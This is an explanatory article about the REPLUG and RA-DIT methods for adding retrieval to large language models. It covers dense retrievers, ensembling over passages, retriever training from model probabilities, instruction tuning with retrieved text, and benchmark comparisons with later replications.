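# REPLUG and RA-DIT: Wen-tau Yih and colleagues on adding retrieval to large language models

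## What problem were REPLUG and RA-DIT meant to solve?

REPLUG and RA-DIT are two methods for giving a large language model access to an outside collection of text while it answers. Both came largely out of Meta's AI research group in 2023, REPLUG in January and RA-DIT in October, and the computer scientist Wen-tau (Scott) Yih is the last author of both papers. In each method, a search component called the retriever fetches short passages related to the question, and the language model receives them along with the question. The main difference is that REPLUG leaves the language model unchanged and at most tunes the retriever, while RA-DIT trains both. RA-DIT therefore requires access to the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs.

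### Knowledge in the weights

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a next token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text.

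Predicting text well requires knowing facts. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, give the example of a sentence about the currency of the United Kingdom with one word missing. A model that assigns high probability to "pound" has in some sense stored the fact, but in its weights rather than in an entry one could look up. It is hard to tell where in the weights the fact is, and storing more facts means training a larger network. Knowledge stored this way is called parametric memory.

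Language models do worst on rare facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took trivia questions and counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer (Dante and Florence, say, for a question about the poet's birthplace). BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who had the background text did best on them. The team also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model, and accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. The counting method is rough, since only about 60% of the documents it picked out held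 anything useful, but that noise would more likely weaken the pattern than create it.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM family and suggested that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare facts. This now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them, meaning that they could supply the fact when given the text that originally preceded it. But without intermediate reasoning, the same models could not reliably produce 25–33% of the facts when the question was reworded or its subject and object were reversed, and they had the most trouble with rare facts.

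Model size still matters for much more obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on such facts, including some about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of parameter count. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li detected no tendency for newer models to hold more facts than older ones of the same size. Bigger models therefore hold more obscure facts, but each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the parameter count, and models still have trouble recalling some of the facts they hold.

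Parametric memory also goes out of date, because the weights stop changing when training stops. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, showed that replacing the text a system searches can update its answers without retraining. They asked a system that searched a copy of Wikipedia about 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When copy and year did not match, it scored 12% and 4%.

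### How a dense retriever finds a passage

The traditional way to search such a store is with BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It works poorly when the query and the useful passage use different words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone asking who "the bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, when the useful passage mentions "the villain Sauron".

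A dense retriever compares meanings instead. The preparation happens in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, which formed their datastore, the outside collection that the system searches. An encoder, itself a neural network, then turned every passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and the system saved the vectors in an index. When a question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The score of passage p for question q is the dot product of the two vectors, meaning that one multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

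sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, with k typically between 20 and 100 in that work. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system has to compute them only once, and specialised software can quickly find the highest-scoring passages even among millions.

Training puts "bad guy" close to "villain". Each training example pairs a question with one passage that answers it and several that do not, and the training procedure adjusts both encoders to raise the right passage's score relative to the others. On real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. Training on a thousand questions was enough to beat BM25. BM25 still did better on SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage, which made shared words a better guide.

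### Earlier designs and the access they needed

By 2022 several groups had joined a retriever to a language model, and every one of the main designs reached inside the model somewhere.

REALM, from Google, and RAG, the system of Lewis and colleagues, both treat the choice of passage as an unknown to average over. For an input x and an answer y, they compute

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top passages z. The first factor comes from the retriever and the second from the language model. Training raises this total for correct answers by gradient descent, which means working out how a small change in each weight would affect the result and then nudging the weights accordingly. REALM does so from the pre-training stage onwards. RAG starts from finished components and fine-tunes the encoder for queries together with BART, a language model of 400 million parameters.

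Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) built *Atlas*, a larger related system, by training a retriever jointly with T5, an open Google model, at sizes up to 11 billion parameters. With 64 training examples, Atlas reached 42.4% on the Natural Questions test, almost 3 points above PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval.

RETRO changes the language model's architecture. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) added layers that let the model attend to retrieved text as it processes a document in chunks of 64 tokens. They usually trained the model from scratch, but could also add the new layers to an existing model and train from there. On the Pile, a broad collection of text, RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, with 25 times fewer parameters.

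The kNN-LM of Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, needs no training, which makes it look like the exception. It runs the model over a body of text and saves, for each token, the model's internal vector for the preceding context. At test time it looks up the saved contexts nearest to the current one, checks which tokens followed them, and blends that evidence with the model's own prediction:

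p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

λ sets how much weight the looked-up evidence gets. On a standard Wikipedia test, adding the lookup cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 16.12. But the lookup uses the model's hidden vectors, so only people with access to those vectors can use it.

Researchers could not use these methods with GPT-3, because OpenAI offered the model only through an API, an interface where the user sends text and gets back text and some probabilities. RETRO inserts layers into the language model, kNN-LM uses its hidden vectors, and RAG, REALM and Atlas update its weights. In *REPLUG*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) call such a model a black box and say that the best ones generally did not support fine-tuning. Even if the provider had offered a fine-tuning service, RETRO and kNN-LM would still not have worked. Fine-tuning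 a large model was also expensive when its weights were open. Shi and colleagues put the hardware for fine-tuning BLOOM-176B at 72 graphics processors costing $15,000 each, or a little over a million dollars.

Part of the earlier approach still works, however, when a model is available only through an API. In REALM, training raises a passage's score when the correct output is more probable with that passage than it is on average across passages. The rule uses only the language model's probabilities. So if an API returns them, one can in principle train a retriever to suit the model without access to its internals, as REPLUG does.

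### Yih's case for an outside store

Yih had a larger ambition than getting around an API. In a talk at an AAAI conference workshop in February 2023, titled *Efficient & Scalable NLP through Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Yih began with the cost of training. One estimate on the slides put GPT-3 at 355 years on a single graphics processor, or about $4.6 million, and PaLM at about $17 million. Yih asked whether an external store of knowledge could replace "cramming knowledge into parameters". A smaller core model would then provide the basic capabilities, and retrieval would supply the relevant knowledge when someone used the model.

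Yih claimed that with this arrangement a model would need fewer parameters for memorisation, and people could more easily trace where a prediction came from and update or expand the datastore without retraining. Yih closed the talk with an "aspirational goal" of a core model that fits on a single GPU and performs comparably to the largest language models available.

The support for these claims was uneven at the time. The experiment with world leaders had directly tested easy updating. RETRO and Atlas provided evidence for parameter savings, and the talk added a 2.7-billion-parameter model for images and text that made better pictures from captions than the 12-billion-parameter DALL-E. The evidence for tracing sources was weaker. A user can see which passages the retriever returned, but Shi and colleagues concede that it is unclear when REPLUG relies on them and when it relies on parametric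 memory. Lewis and colleagues had already seen their system mix the two. A passage would prompt it to begin the title of a Hemingway novel, and the model could then finish the title from parametric memory.

REPLUG is also a slightly odd choice of evidence for the single-GPU goal, since its headline results come from adding retrieval to models with 175 billion parameters. Those results show that retrieval improves a large model, but not that a small model can do without the stored knowledge. Retrieval may not fully replace that knowledge either, because *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model built to work with search, notes that domain knowledge helps a model write good search queries.

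### The authors and the tests

Weijia Shi, a University of Washington researcher then interning at Meta, led REPLUG with co-authors from Washington, Stanford, KAIST and Meta. *RA-DIT* (2023) lists Xi Victoria Lin, Xilun Chen and Mingda Chen, all at Meta, as equal first authors. Shi, Rich James, Mike Lewis, Luke Zettlemoyer and Yih worked on both papers. Yih is listed last on each, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work, so neither method should be credited to him alone.

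REPLUG and RA-DIT continue Yih's earlier work on retrieval. Yih joined Meta in 2019 or soon after, following twelve years at Microsoft Research and two at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and was the last author of the dense passage retrieval paper and a co-author of RAG. Of the two 2023 methods, only REPLUG treats the language model as a black box. RA-DIT fine-tunes LLaMA, a family of models whose weights Meta's researchers could access.

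Both papers report results with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or with a handful, often five (five-shot). They share several tests and measures:

- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, among them law, mathematics and US history.
- Natural Questions consists of real Google searches whose answers annotators located in Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions and answers collected from the web.
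- KILT bundles tasks that depend on outside knowledge, such as checking a claim or working out which entity a phrase refers to. Only RA-DIT uses it, and only seven of its tasks.
- Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as an accepted answer, so a model that wraps the right name in a sentence gets nothing. Lin and colleagues think this is why their zero-shot scores for plain LLaMA are lower than the ones its developers published.
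- Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts running text, and lower is better. One adds up the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens and divides by the length of the text in bytes. A score of 1 is what a model would get by giving each byte a probability of one half.

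## How does REPLUG work, and how much did it help?

REPLUG, short for "retrieve and plug", runs the language model once for each of the top retrieved passages, with that passage placed in front of the user's text, and averages the predictions. An optional further stage, LM-supervised retrieval (LSR), trains the retriever to score passages higher when they raise the probability the model assigns to the correct text.

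### One run per passage

Shi and colleagues start from Contriever, a dense retriever that an earlier team had trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. It uses one encoder to turn both queries and passages into vectors. The score s(d, x) of passage d for input x is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they point in the same direction.

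The obvious way to use the top passages is to paste them all into one prompt, a method known as concatenation. But a model can take in only so many tokens at once (2,048 in the case of LLaMA), and ten passages plus a few worked examples could exceed that limit. REPLUG instead runs the model k times, with one passage in front of the input each time, and takes a weighted average of the k output distributions. Researchers call such an average an ensemble:

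p(y | x) = Σ λ(d, x) × p(y | d ∘ x)

Here d ∘ x means the passage followed by the input, and the sum runs over the k retrieved passages. The weights come from the similarity scores, scaled so that they add up to 1:

λ(d, x) = exp(s(d, x)) / Σ exp(s(d′, x))

The formula has the same form as the one in REALM and RAG, except that the language model's part is fixed. To generate text, a program computes the average, picks a token, appends it to all k prompts and repeats. In RA-DIT, Lin and colleagues reuse the ensemble, but the model writes a complete answer from each passage and they then average the probabilities of whole answers. This needs fewer graphics processors.

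Suppose passage A has similarity 0.8 and passage B has similarity 0.6. The model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1 given A and 0.5 given B. The weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the mixture gives the correct token a probability of 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.28. If the similarities were swapped, that probability would be 0.32.

Ranking the better passage first gains only 0.04 here because the weights are nearly equal. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so no passage can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. The top ten passages will usually have much closer scores than that. If their scores all lie within 0.1 of each other, the largest weight is at most 11% bigger than the smallest, and REPLUG is close to taking a plain average. The retriever then affects the result mainly through which passages it retrieves. RA-DIT uses dot products, which have no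 such limit. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the top three of ten passages got weights of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.13, compared with 0.10 each under an even split.

### Training the retriever on the model's preferences

LSR repeats four steps:

1. The retriever fetches the top k passages for an input x and turns their scores into probabilities, the retrieval likelihood: P(d | x) = exp(s(d, x)/γ) / Σ exp(s(d′, x)/γ). The number γ is a temperature, and a low one exaggerates differences between scores.
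2. The language model reads x with each passage in turn and gives a probability for the true continuation y. The same kind of formula turns these numbers into the model likelihood: Q(d | x, y) = exp(p(y | d, x)/β) / Σ exp(p(y | d′, x)/β), where β is another temperature.
3. The training program computes the KL divergence between the two, Σ P(d | x) × ln(P(d | x) / Q(d | x, y)), which is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge. Gradient descent then adjusts the retriever to reduce it.
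4. Every so often the program recomputes all the passage vectors and rebuilds the index, because the encoder that produced the old ones has changed.

In the example, a temperature of 0.1 gives A and B retrieval likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.12, while the model likelihoods are 0.02 and 0.98. The KL divergence is about 3.2, so training pushes B's score up and A's down. Once A and B have swapped similarity scores, the divergence falls to about 0.13. But the ensemble formula has no temperature, so the same scores that give 0.88 and 0.12 in training give 0.55 and 0.45 when REPLUG answers a question.

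Taken literally, the formula for Q would give every passage practically the same value. The continuations used in training were 128 tokens long, and the probability of any particular run of 128 tokens is typically far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Dividing such a number by 0.1 still leaves it so close to zero that its exponential is practically 1. The team presumably rescaled the probabilities first, most likely by averaging over tokens, which fits their stated goal of finding passages that lower perplexity.

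The supervising model was GPT-3 Curie, a 6.7-billion-parameter model available only through OpenAI's API. Shi and colleagues took 800,000 sequences of 256 tokens from the Pile and used the first half of each as the input and the second half as the true continuation. The datastore for training held 36 million passages of 128 tokens, none of them from the documents that supplied the queries, so that the retriever couldn't find the continuation itself. For each query the retriever fetched 20 passages, and both temperatures were 0.1. Training ran for 25,000 steps of 64 queries each, or two passes through the data, and the team refreshed the index every 3,000 steps. Over those 1.6 million queries, Curie had to score up to 32 million passages, so LSR takes a lot of API calls.

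The team then used this one retriever, tuned on Curie, with all the other models in its LSR experiments.

### What the experiments found

The results date from early 2023, and OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3 models and Codex, a 175-billion-parameter model known mainly for writing code. Each test used the top ten passages. These came from a datastore of 367 million passages of the Pile's training text for the Pile test, and from Wikipedia as of December 2018 for the others. Codex received five worked examples on MMLU and 16 on the two question-answering tests.

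| Test and model | Model alone | Ten passages in one prompt | REPLUG | REPLUG with LSR | Total gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, GPT-3 Davinci (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.80 | – | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 6.3% |
| MMLU, Codex (%) | 68.3 | – | 71.4 | 71.8 | 3.5 points | 5.1% |
| Natural Questions, Codex (%) | 40.6 | 44.2 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 4.9 points | 12% |
| TriviaQA, Codex (%) | 73.6 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 3.7 points | 5% |

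Shi and colleagues report gains as a percentage of the starting score, which is easy to misread because the scores are themselves percentages. The 5.1% gain on MMLU in their abstract is 3.5 percentage points, and the 12% gain on Natural Questions is 4.9 points.

REPLUG improved all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on the Pile, on average by just under 5% with the original retriever and 7.7% with the tuned one. Some of this gain may come from retrieving near-copies of the test text, since the retrieved passages also come from the Pile. The Pile's creators had tried to remove duplicates between its parts, and Shi and colleagues did no further filtering.

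Yih and colleagues took the extra gain from LSR as evidence that it helps to adapt a retriever to "the target LM". But they had adapted the retriever only to Curie. Tuning improved Curie's score by 0.03 bits per byte and those of the other GPT-3 models by 0.02, a difference that could be due to rounding, while two of the GPT-2 models gained 0.05 and 0.06. It seems more likely that LSR made Contriever better at finding text that helps with prediction in general. If so, people could tune a retriever once and use it with many models.

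On MMLU, Codex with REPLUG and LSR came close to Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned Google model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 72.2%. REPLUG with LSR raised Codex's score by 3.0 points in the social sciences and by 1.1 points in science, technology and mathematics. Shi and colleagues suggest that the gain in technical subjects may mean that retrieval helps with problem-solving. A gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that, especially as many of these questions also test facts found in Wikipedia.

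On the question-answering tests, REPLUG with LSR beat Atlas when Atlas had only 64 training examples. But it scored well below the 60.4% that Atlas got when trained on the full Natural Questions training set. Shi and colleagues think this gap exists because many test questions have near-duplicates in the training set, and they cite an earlier finding that 32.5% of the Natural Questions test overlaps with the training set.

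Averaging several predictions can improve accuracy even when the inputs add no information, so the team also ran Curie on the Pile with randomly chosen passages. Its predictions got worse, which showed that the gains from retrieval depended on the content of the passages. With retrieved passages, Curie's predictions kept improving as the number of passages rose, and ten were enough for most of the benefit.

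That control doesn't test whether the ensemble is better than one long prompt. The paper's only evidence on this is the row for Codex with ten Contriever passages concatenated, which Shi and colleagues attribute to separate work by Si and colleagues. Concatenation alone accounts for most of the gain, 3.6 of the 4.9 points on Natural Questions and 2.4 of the 3.7 on TriviaQA. The rest comes from the two parts specific to REPLUG. The ensemble adds 0.5 and 0.8 points, and LSR adds another 0.8 and 0.5. The ensemble's half a point on Natural Questions is about 18 of the 3,610 test questions, and small differences between the two teams' prompts could produce a gap of that size.

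### The ensemble against one long prompt

Shi and colleagues write that the ensemble takes no more computation than concatenation, even though it runs the model k times, because each run relates the input to just one passage. That holds for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, as long as the input is short. If the input and each of ten passages are 128 tokens long, one combined prompt has 1,408 tokens and about 2 million pairs of tokens, while ten separate prompts have about 0.66 million pairs. But in a large model with short prompts, most of the computation grows with the number of tokens, and the separate prompts have 2,560 tokens in total because the model reads the input ten times.

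With longer inputs, the ensemble requires more computation by both measures. Suppose the question and its worked examples take up 1,500 tokens. The single prompt then has 2,780 tokens, and the ten prompts have 16,280 in total, with more than three times as many token pairs. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues call the ensemble computationally expensive when the prompts share a long opening, such as the same worked examples. Software can avoid some of this computation by processing the shared opening once and reusing the result.

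Lin and colleagues also compared the two methods directly on six KILT tasks, giving a fine-tuned LLaMA with 65 billion parameters three passages and no worked examples. Concatenation averaged 50.9 and the ensemble 50.1, but the differences on some tasks were larger. Concatenation scored 52.2 to the ensemble's 45.2 on a task that involves naming the Wikipedia page for a highlighted phrase. The ensemble scored 52.8 to concatenation's 47.9 on T-REx, which asks for facts such as a person's birthplace. The comparison probably favours the ensemble slightly, since the team had fine-tuned this model with one passage at a time.

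On HotpotQA, where answers depend on facts from two passages, the ensemble scored 39.9 and concatenation 39.5. One would expect the ensemble to struggle with such questions because no single run includes both passages, and Lin and colleagues found the result somewhat unexpected. They also note that the retriever rarely found useful passages for these questions, so there may have been little for either method to combine.

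Shi and colleagues released their code and published the paper at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. Other researchers have since run the method against ordinary retrieval, with less favourable results. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *FlashRAG*, tested many retrieval methods under the same conditions, using Llama-3-8B, a retriever called E5 and five passages per question. REPLUG did worse than ordinary concatenation on four of six datasets:

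| Dataset | No retrieval | Concatenation | REPLUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.6 | 35.1 | 28.9 |
| TriviaQA | 55.7 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| HotpotQA | 28.4 | 35.3 | 31.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.9 | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| PopQA | 21.7 | 36.7 | 27.8 |
| WebQuestions | 18.8 | 15.7 | 20.2 |

The gaps on Natural Questions and PopQA are large. REPLUG's advantage is clearest on WebQuestions, where concatenation did worse than no retrieval. Averaging over separate runs may limit the damage from distracting passages, although it did not on 2WikiMultihopQA.

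Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, found almost no difference between REPLUG and concatenation. They used the same retriever, again with five passages, and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on six datasets. In the twelve comparisons, the two methods never differed by more than 0.64 points. REPLUG scored higher in two, the same in two and lower in eight. On HotpotQA, Llama got 23.9% without retrieval, 42.3% with concatenation and 42.1% with REPLUG. The paper is mainly about improving the datastore by having a language model condense useful passages into short notes and add them to it. With these notes, REPLUG reached 43.1% on HotpotQA and concatenation reached 43.6%, so REPLUG's good score there did not come from the ensemble.

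It is unclear why one team found gaps of six to nine points on some datasets while Lu and colleagues found almost none, since their set-ups were so similar. Lu and colleagues' results are oddly close for two methods that produce answers so differently. With Gemma, both methods got exactly the same score on HotpotQA's 7,405 questions. Perhaps their version of REPLUG behaves much like concatenation in practice. Neither study gives a reason to prefer the ensemble when the passages fit into one prompt.

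Both studies used an untuned retriever, so they don't test LSR. The closest method Jin and colleagues tested is AAR, which also fine-tunes Contriever. It scored below the untuned E5 on five of the six datasets. Starting with a better retriever may matter more than tuning an older one.

### Which models still return probabilities

REPLUG depends on output probabilities, which the GPT-3 API supplied. Many leading commercial models no longer return them through the interfaces developers commonly use.

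Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* is a documentation page on using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. It lists the request for log probabilities (the form in which APIs usually supply probabilities) as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty". Whether OpenAI supplies them depends on the model. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its main interfaces, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Older models such as GPT-4o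 do return probabilities, and OpenAI still lists some versions of GPT-4o. Jiri_Podivin asked about the feature for Google's Gemini in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a 2025 thread on Google's forum, and was told that the OpenAI-compatible interface did not support it yet. That reply doesn't cover Google's own interface.

LSR is harder to use through a chat API than the ensemble is, because it needs the probability of text that the trainer supplies, such as the true next 128 tokens of a web page. Chat APIs normally give probabilities only for tokens the model has generated itself. For a multiple-choice question, the ensemble can use just the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens. But reasoning models pose a problem for the ensemble, because each run would write its own chain of reasoning before the answer, so the runs would have no shared next token to average over. A developer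 could let every run finish and take a weighted vote among the answers, but Shi and colleagues did not test that method.

Open-weight models avoid these obstacles, because anyone who runs one can read its probabilities. The retriever also doesn't have to be tuned with the same model it will be used with, since tuning with Curie also helped Codex. One could therefore tune the retriever with LSR on an open model, then put the passages it finds into a single prompt for a closed model, which requires no probabilities from the closed model. Shi and colleagues don't report results for this combination. Their only row of results with concatenated passages uses Contriever without tuning.

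## What does RA-DIT add by training both the model and the retriever?

In RA-DIT (retrieval-augmented dual instruction tuning), Lin and colleagues train LLaMA and the retriever in separate steps, then answer questions with REPLUG's ensemble. The training helps a lot when the prompt contains no worked examples, but only a little when it contains five. In *Towards Large Language Models for Everyone*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on RA-DIT, Lin (2024) credits Yih with "research leadership" of the work.

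### Training the language model

The first step is a form of instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions with answers. The team used 20 existing datasets covering dialogue, general questions, reading comprehension, summarisation and step-by-step reasoning. For most items, the retriever fetches three passages and the team makes three training examples, each with one passage in front of the instruction. The model therefore trains on the same kind of prompt it gets in the ensemble.

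On their conference slides, Lin and colleagues show a question about a graphics card that keeps failing with an error. One retrieved passage discusses damage to a chip, and another argues that Microsoft should leave the hardware market. Both are paired with the same target answer, which warns against certain cable splitters and converters. The team hoped that such examples would teach the model to use helpful passages and ignore the rest.

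In symbols, training minimises

loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | cᵢⱼ ∘ xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th instruction, yᵢ its answer and cᵢⱼ the j-th passage retrieved for it. Only the tokens of the answer count, so training does not reward the model for predicting the instruction or the passage. Some tasks make sense only with a particular text, such as summarising an article or answering "when was the writer born?". For these, the team skipped retrieval and put the dataset's own text in the passage's place.

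The team tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters on 8, 16 and 64 A100 graphics processors. No run lasted more than 500 steps, and the best version of the largest model came at step 300. By then, tuning had used at most 79 million tokens (300 steps of 128 sequences, each up to 2,048 tokens long), whereas LLaMA's original training used more than a trillion. The team calls the method lightweight, which is fair compared with pre-training, though most people still didn't have access to 64 A100s.

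### Training the retriever

In the second step, the team used LSR to tune DRAGON+, a dense retriever that Yih and Xilun Chen helped build. The datastore held 399 million passages, 37 million of them from Wikipedia as of December 2021 and the rest from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

RA-DIT's version of LSR takes less compute than REPLUG's. LLaMA 65B scores ten passages for each training example once, before training. Training changes only the query encoder, so the passage vectors remain valid and the index does not need rebuilding. RA-DIT also uses a lower temperature, 0.01 instead of 0.1, which makes the targets much sharper. If one passage gives the correct text a probability 0.05 higher than another does, its target is about 150 times as large, compared with 1.6 times in REPLUG.

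Leaving the passage encoder unchanged also gave better results. Lin and colleagues tested retrievers with the original LLaMA 65B and five worked examples, and the untuned DRAGON+ averaged 57.4 over nine tasks. Tuning both encoders on plain text lowered this to 55.8, while tuning only the query encoder raised it to 57.8. Izacard and colleagues had found a similar effect in Atlas with 64 training examples per task, but with 1,024, tuning both encoders was slightly better. They attributed the effect to overfitting on the smaller set. That explanation fits RA-DIT less well, since its retriever trained on far more text.

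About 95% of the retriever's training data is plain text. For each of 900,000 passages from the datastore, the team used the first 50 tokens as the input and the last 50 as the text to predict. The other 5% comes from ten question-answering and dialogue datasets. This mixture raised the nine-task average by 0.6 points, compared with 0.4 for plain text alone and 0.1 for task data alone.

Two other groups were training models to use retrieved text at about the same time. Self-RAG trains a model to fetch passages on demand and to write special markers that grade the passages and its own answer. SAIL trains a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that combine an instruction with several search results, but it does not train the search system.

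### Results against REPLUG and Atlas

Lin and colleagues compared RA-DIT with their own version of REPLUG, which combined the original LLaMA 65B with the untuned DRAGON+. Their main average covers MMLU, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and ELI5, which asks for paragraph-length explanations. This four-task average is the fairer test because they used development questions from the other six tasks to choose training settings. All scores in the table are for 65-billion-parameter models in 2023.

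| Test | LLaMA alone | LLaMA with REPLUG | RA-DIT | Gain over REPLUG | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, zero-shot | 32.9 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 4.0 points | 8.9% |
| Four tasks, five-shot | 47.2 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 0.7 points | 1.4% |
| Natural Questions, zero-shot | 5.2 | 28.8 | 35.2 | 6.4 points | 22% |
| Natural Questions, five-shot | 31.6 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 1.6 points | 3.8% |
| All ten tasks, zero-shot | 22.8 | 43.1 | 50.5 | 7.4 points | 17% |
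| All ten tasks, five-shot | 45.0 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 2.5 points | 4.7% |

The percentages in RA-DIT's abstract and introduction are relative gains, as they are in REPLUG's. Adding retrieval alone had already raised LLaMA's score by 3.9 points on the four tasks with five examples.

About 86% of the ten-task average gain of 2.5 points in the five-shot setting comes from two tasks. RA-DIT beat REPLUG by 9.4 points on AIDA, the task of naming the Wikipedia page for a highlighted phrase, and by 12.0 on Zero-Shot RE, which asks for single facts about a person or thing. On the development questions for these tasks, RA-DIT was 1.2 points behind on AIDA and only 1.5 ahead on Zero-Shot RE. The reason for this difference is unclear, and the four-task average is probably a better guide than the ten-task one.

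The team also tuned RA-DIT further on 64 examples from each task and compared it with the jointly trained Atlas. RA-DIT averaged 60.9 over eight tasks, and Atlas averaged 56.8. This is weak evidence about the training methods, because the systems differ in many other ways. RA-DIT has 65 billion parameters and Atlas has 11 billion. Izacard and colleagues tuned a separate copy of Atlas for each task, while Lin and colleagues tuned one model on the combined examples from all the tasks. That makes RA-DIT more convenient, but it also means the model saw several times as many examples.

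The base model probably explains much of the gap. Over the same eight tasks, the untuned LLaMA with REPLUG and five examples in its prompt averaged 55.0, less than two points below Atlas. RA-DIT led Atlas by about 14 points on both AIDA and T-REx but by less than a point on average across the other six tasks, and Atlas scored higher on TriviaQA and, narrowly, on fact-checking. Still, the comparison shows that one can build a competitive system without the extra pre-training that Atlas needed.

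### Where the gain comes from

Lin and colleagues trained another copy of LLaMA 65B on the same tasks without retrieval, to separate the effect of training with retrieved passages from that of instruction tuning in general. They then gave each model ten passages from the untuned DRAGON+ and averaged its scores over the six development tasks.

| Language model | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
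| Original LLaMA | 44.3 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Instruction tuning with retrieved passages | 51.0 | 55.8 |

In the zero-shot setting, tuning with retrieved passages raised the score by 6.7 points over the original model, and ordinary instruction tuning accounts for about half of that. The remaining 3.2 points are good evidence that training with retrieved passages helps, because the ordinary instruction tuning also included reading comprehension and summarisation, which involve working from a given text, though not from retrieved passages. The effect varied by task. Over ordinary instruction tuning, training with retrieved passages raised scores by 11.1 points on Zero-Shot RE and 8.6 on T-REx, but lowered them by 4.2 on fact-checking and 3.3 on AIDA.

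The original LLaMA did best with five examples in the prompt, even though the team had decided when to stop training based on scores on these same six tasks, which should have favoured the tuned model. Lin notes that the thesis's earlier work on instruction tuning had found the same pattern. This is probably because five examples already show the model what kind of answer the task calls for, which is much of what tuning teaches. Even without any passages, five examples raised the original LLaMA's score on T-REx from 1.2% to 52.3%.

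A further experiment combined each version of LLaMA with each version of the retriever. These are five-shot averages over the development questions for all ten tasks:

| | Original DRAGON+ | Tuned DRAGON+ |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| Tuned LLaMA | 53.9 | 54.6 |

In the five-shot setting, tuning the language model alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, tuning the retriever alone raised it by 0.6, and tuning both raised it by 0.8. Most of this small gain came from the retriever, which the team trained on 16 processors, compared with 64 for the language model. Some individual scores changed more than the average, with language model tuning raising MMLU by 3.1 points and lowering T-REx by 2.9.

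The choice of retriever mattered far more than tuning it. With the original LLaMA and five examples, the ten-task average was 45.0 without retrieval, 47.5 with Contriever and 53.4 with DRAGON+. Switching from Contriever, which REPLUG started with, to DRAGON+ gained 5.9 points, about ten times the gain from tuning DRAGON+. A version of Contriever trained further on web search queries scored 51.8, which suggests that ordinary search training accounts for a large part of the difference between the two retrievers.

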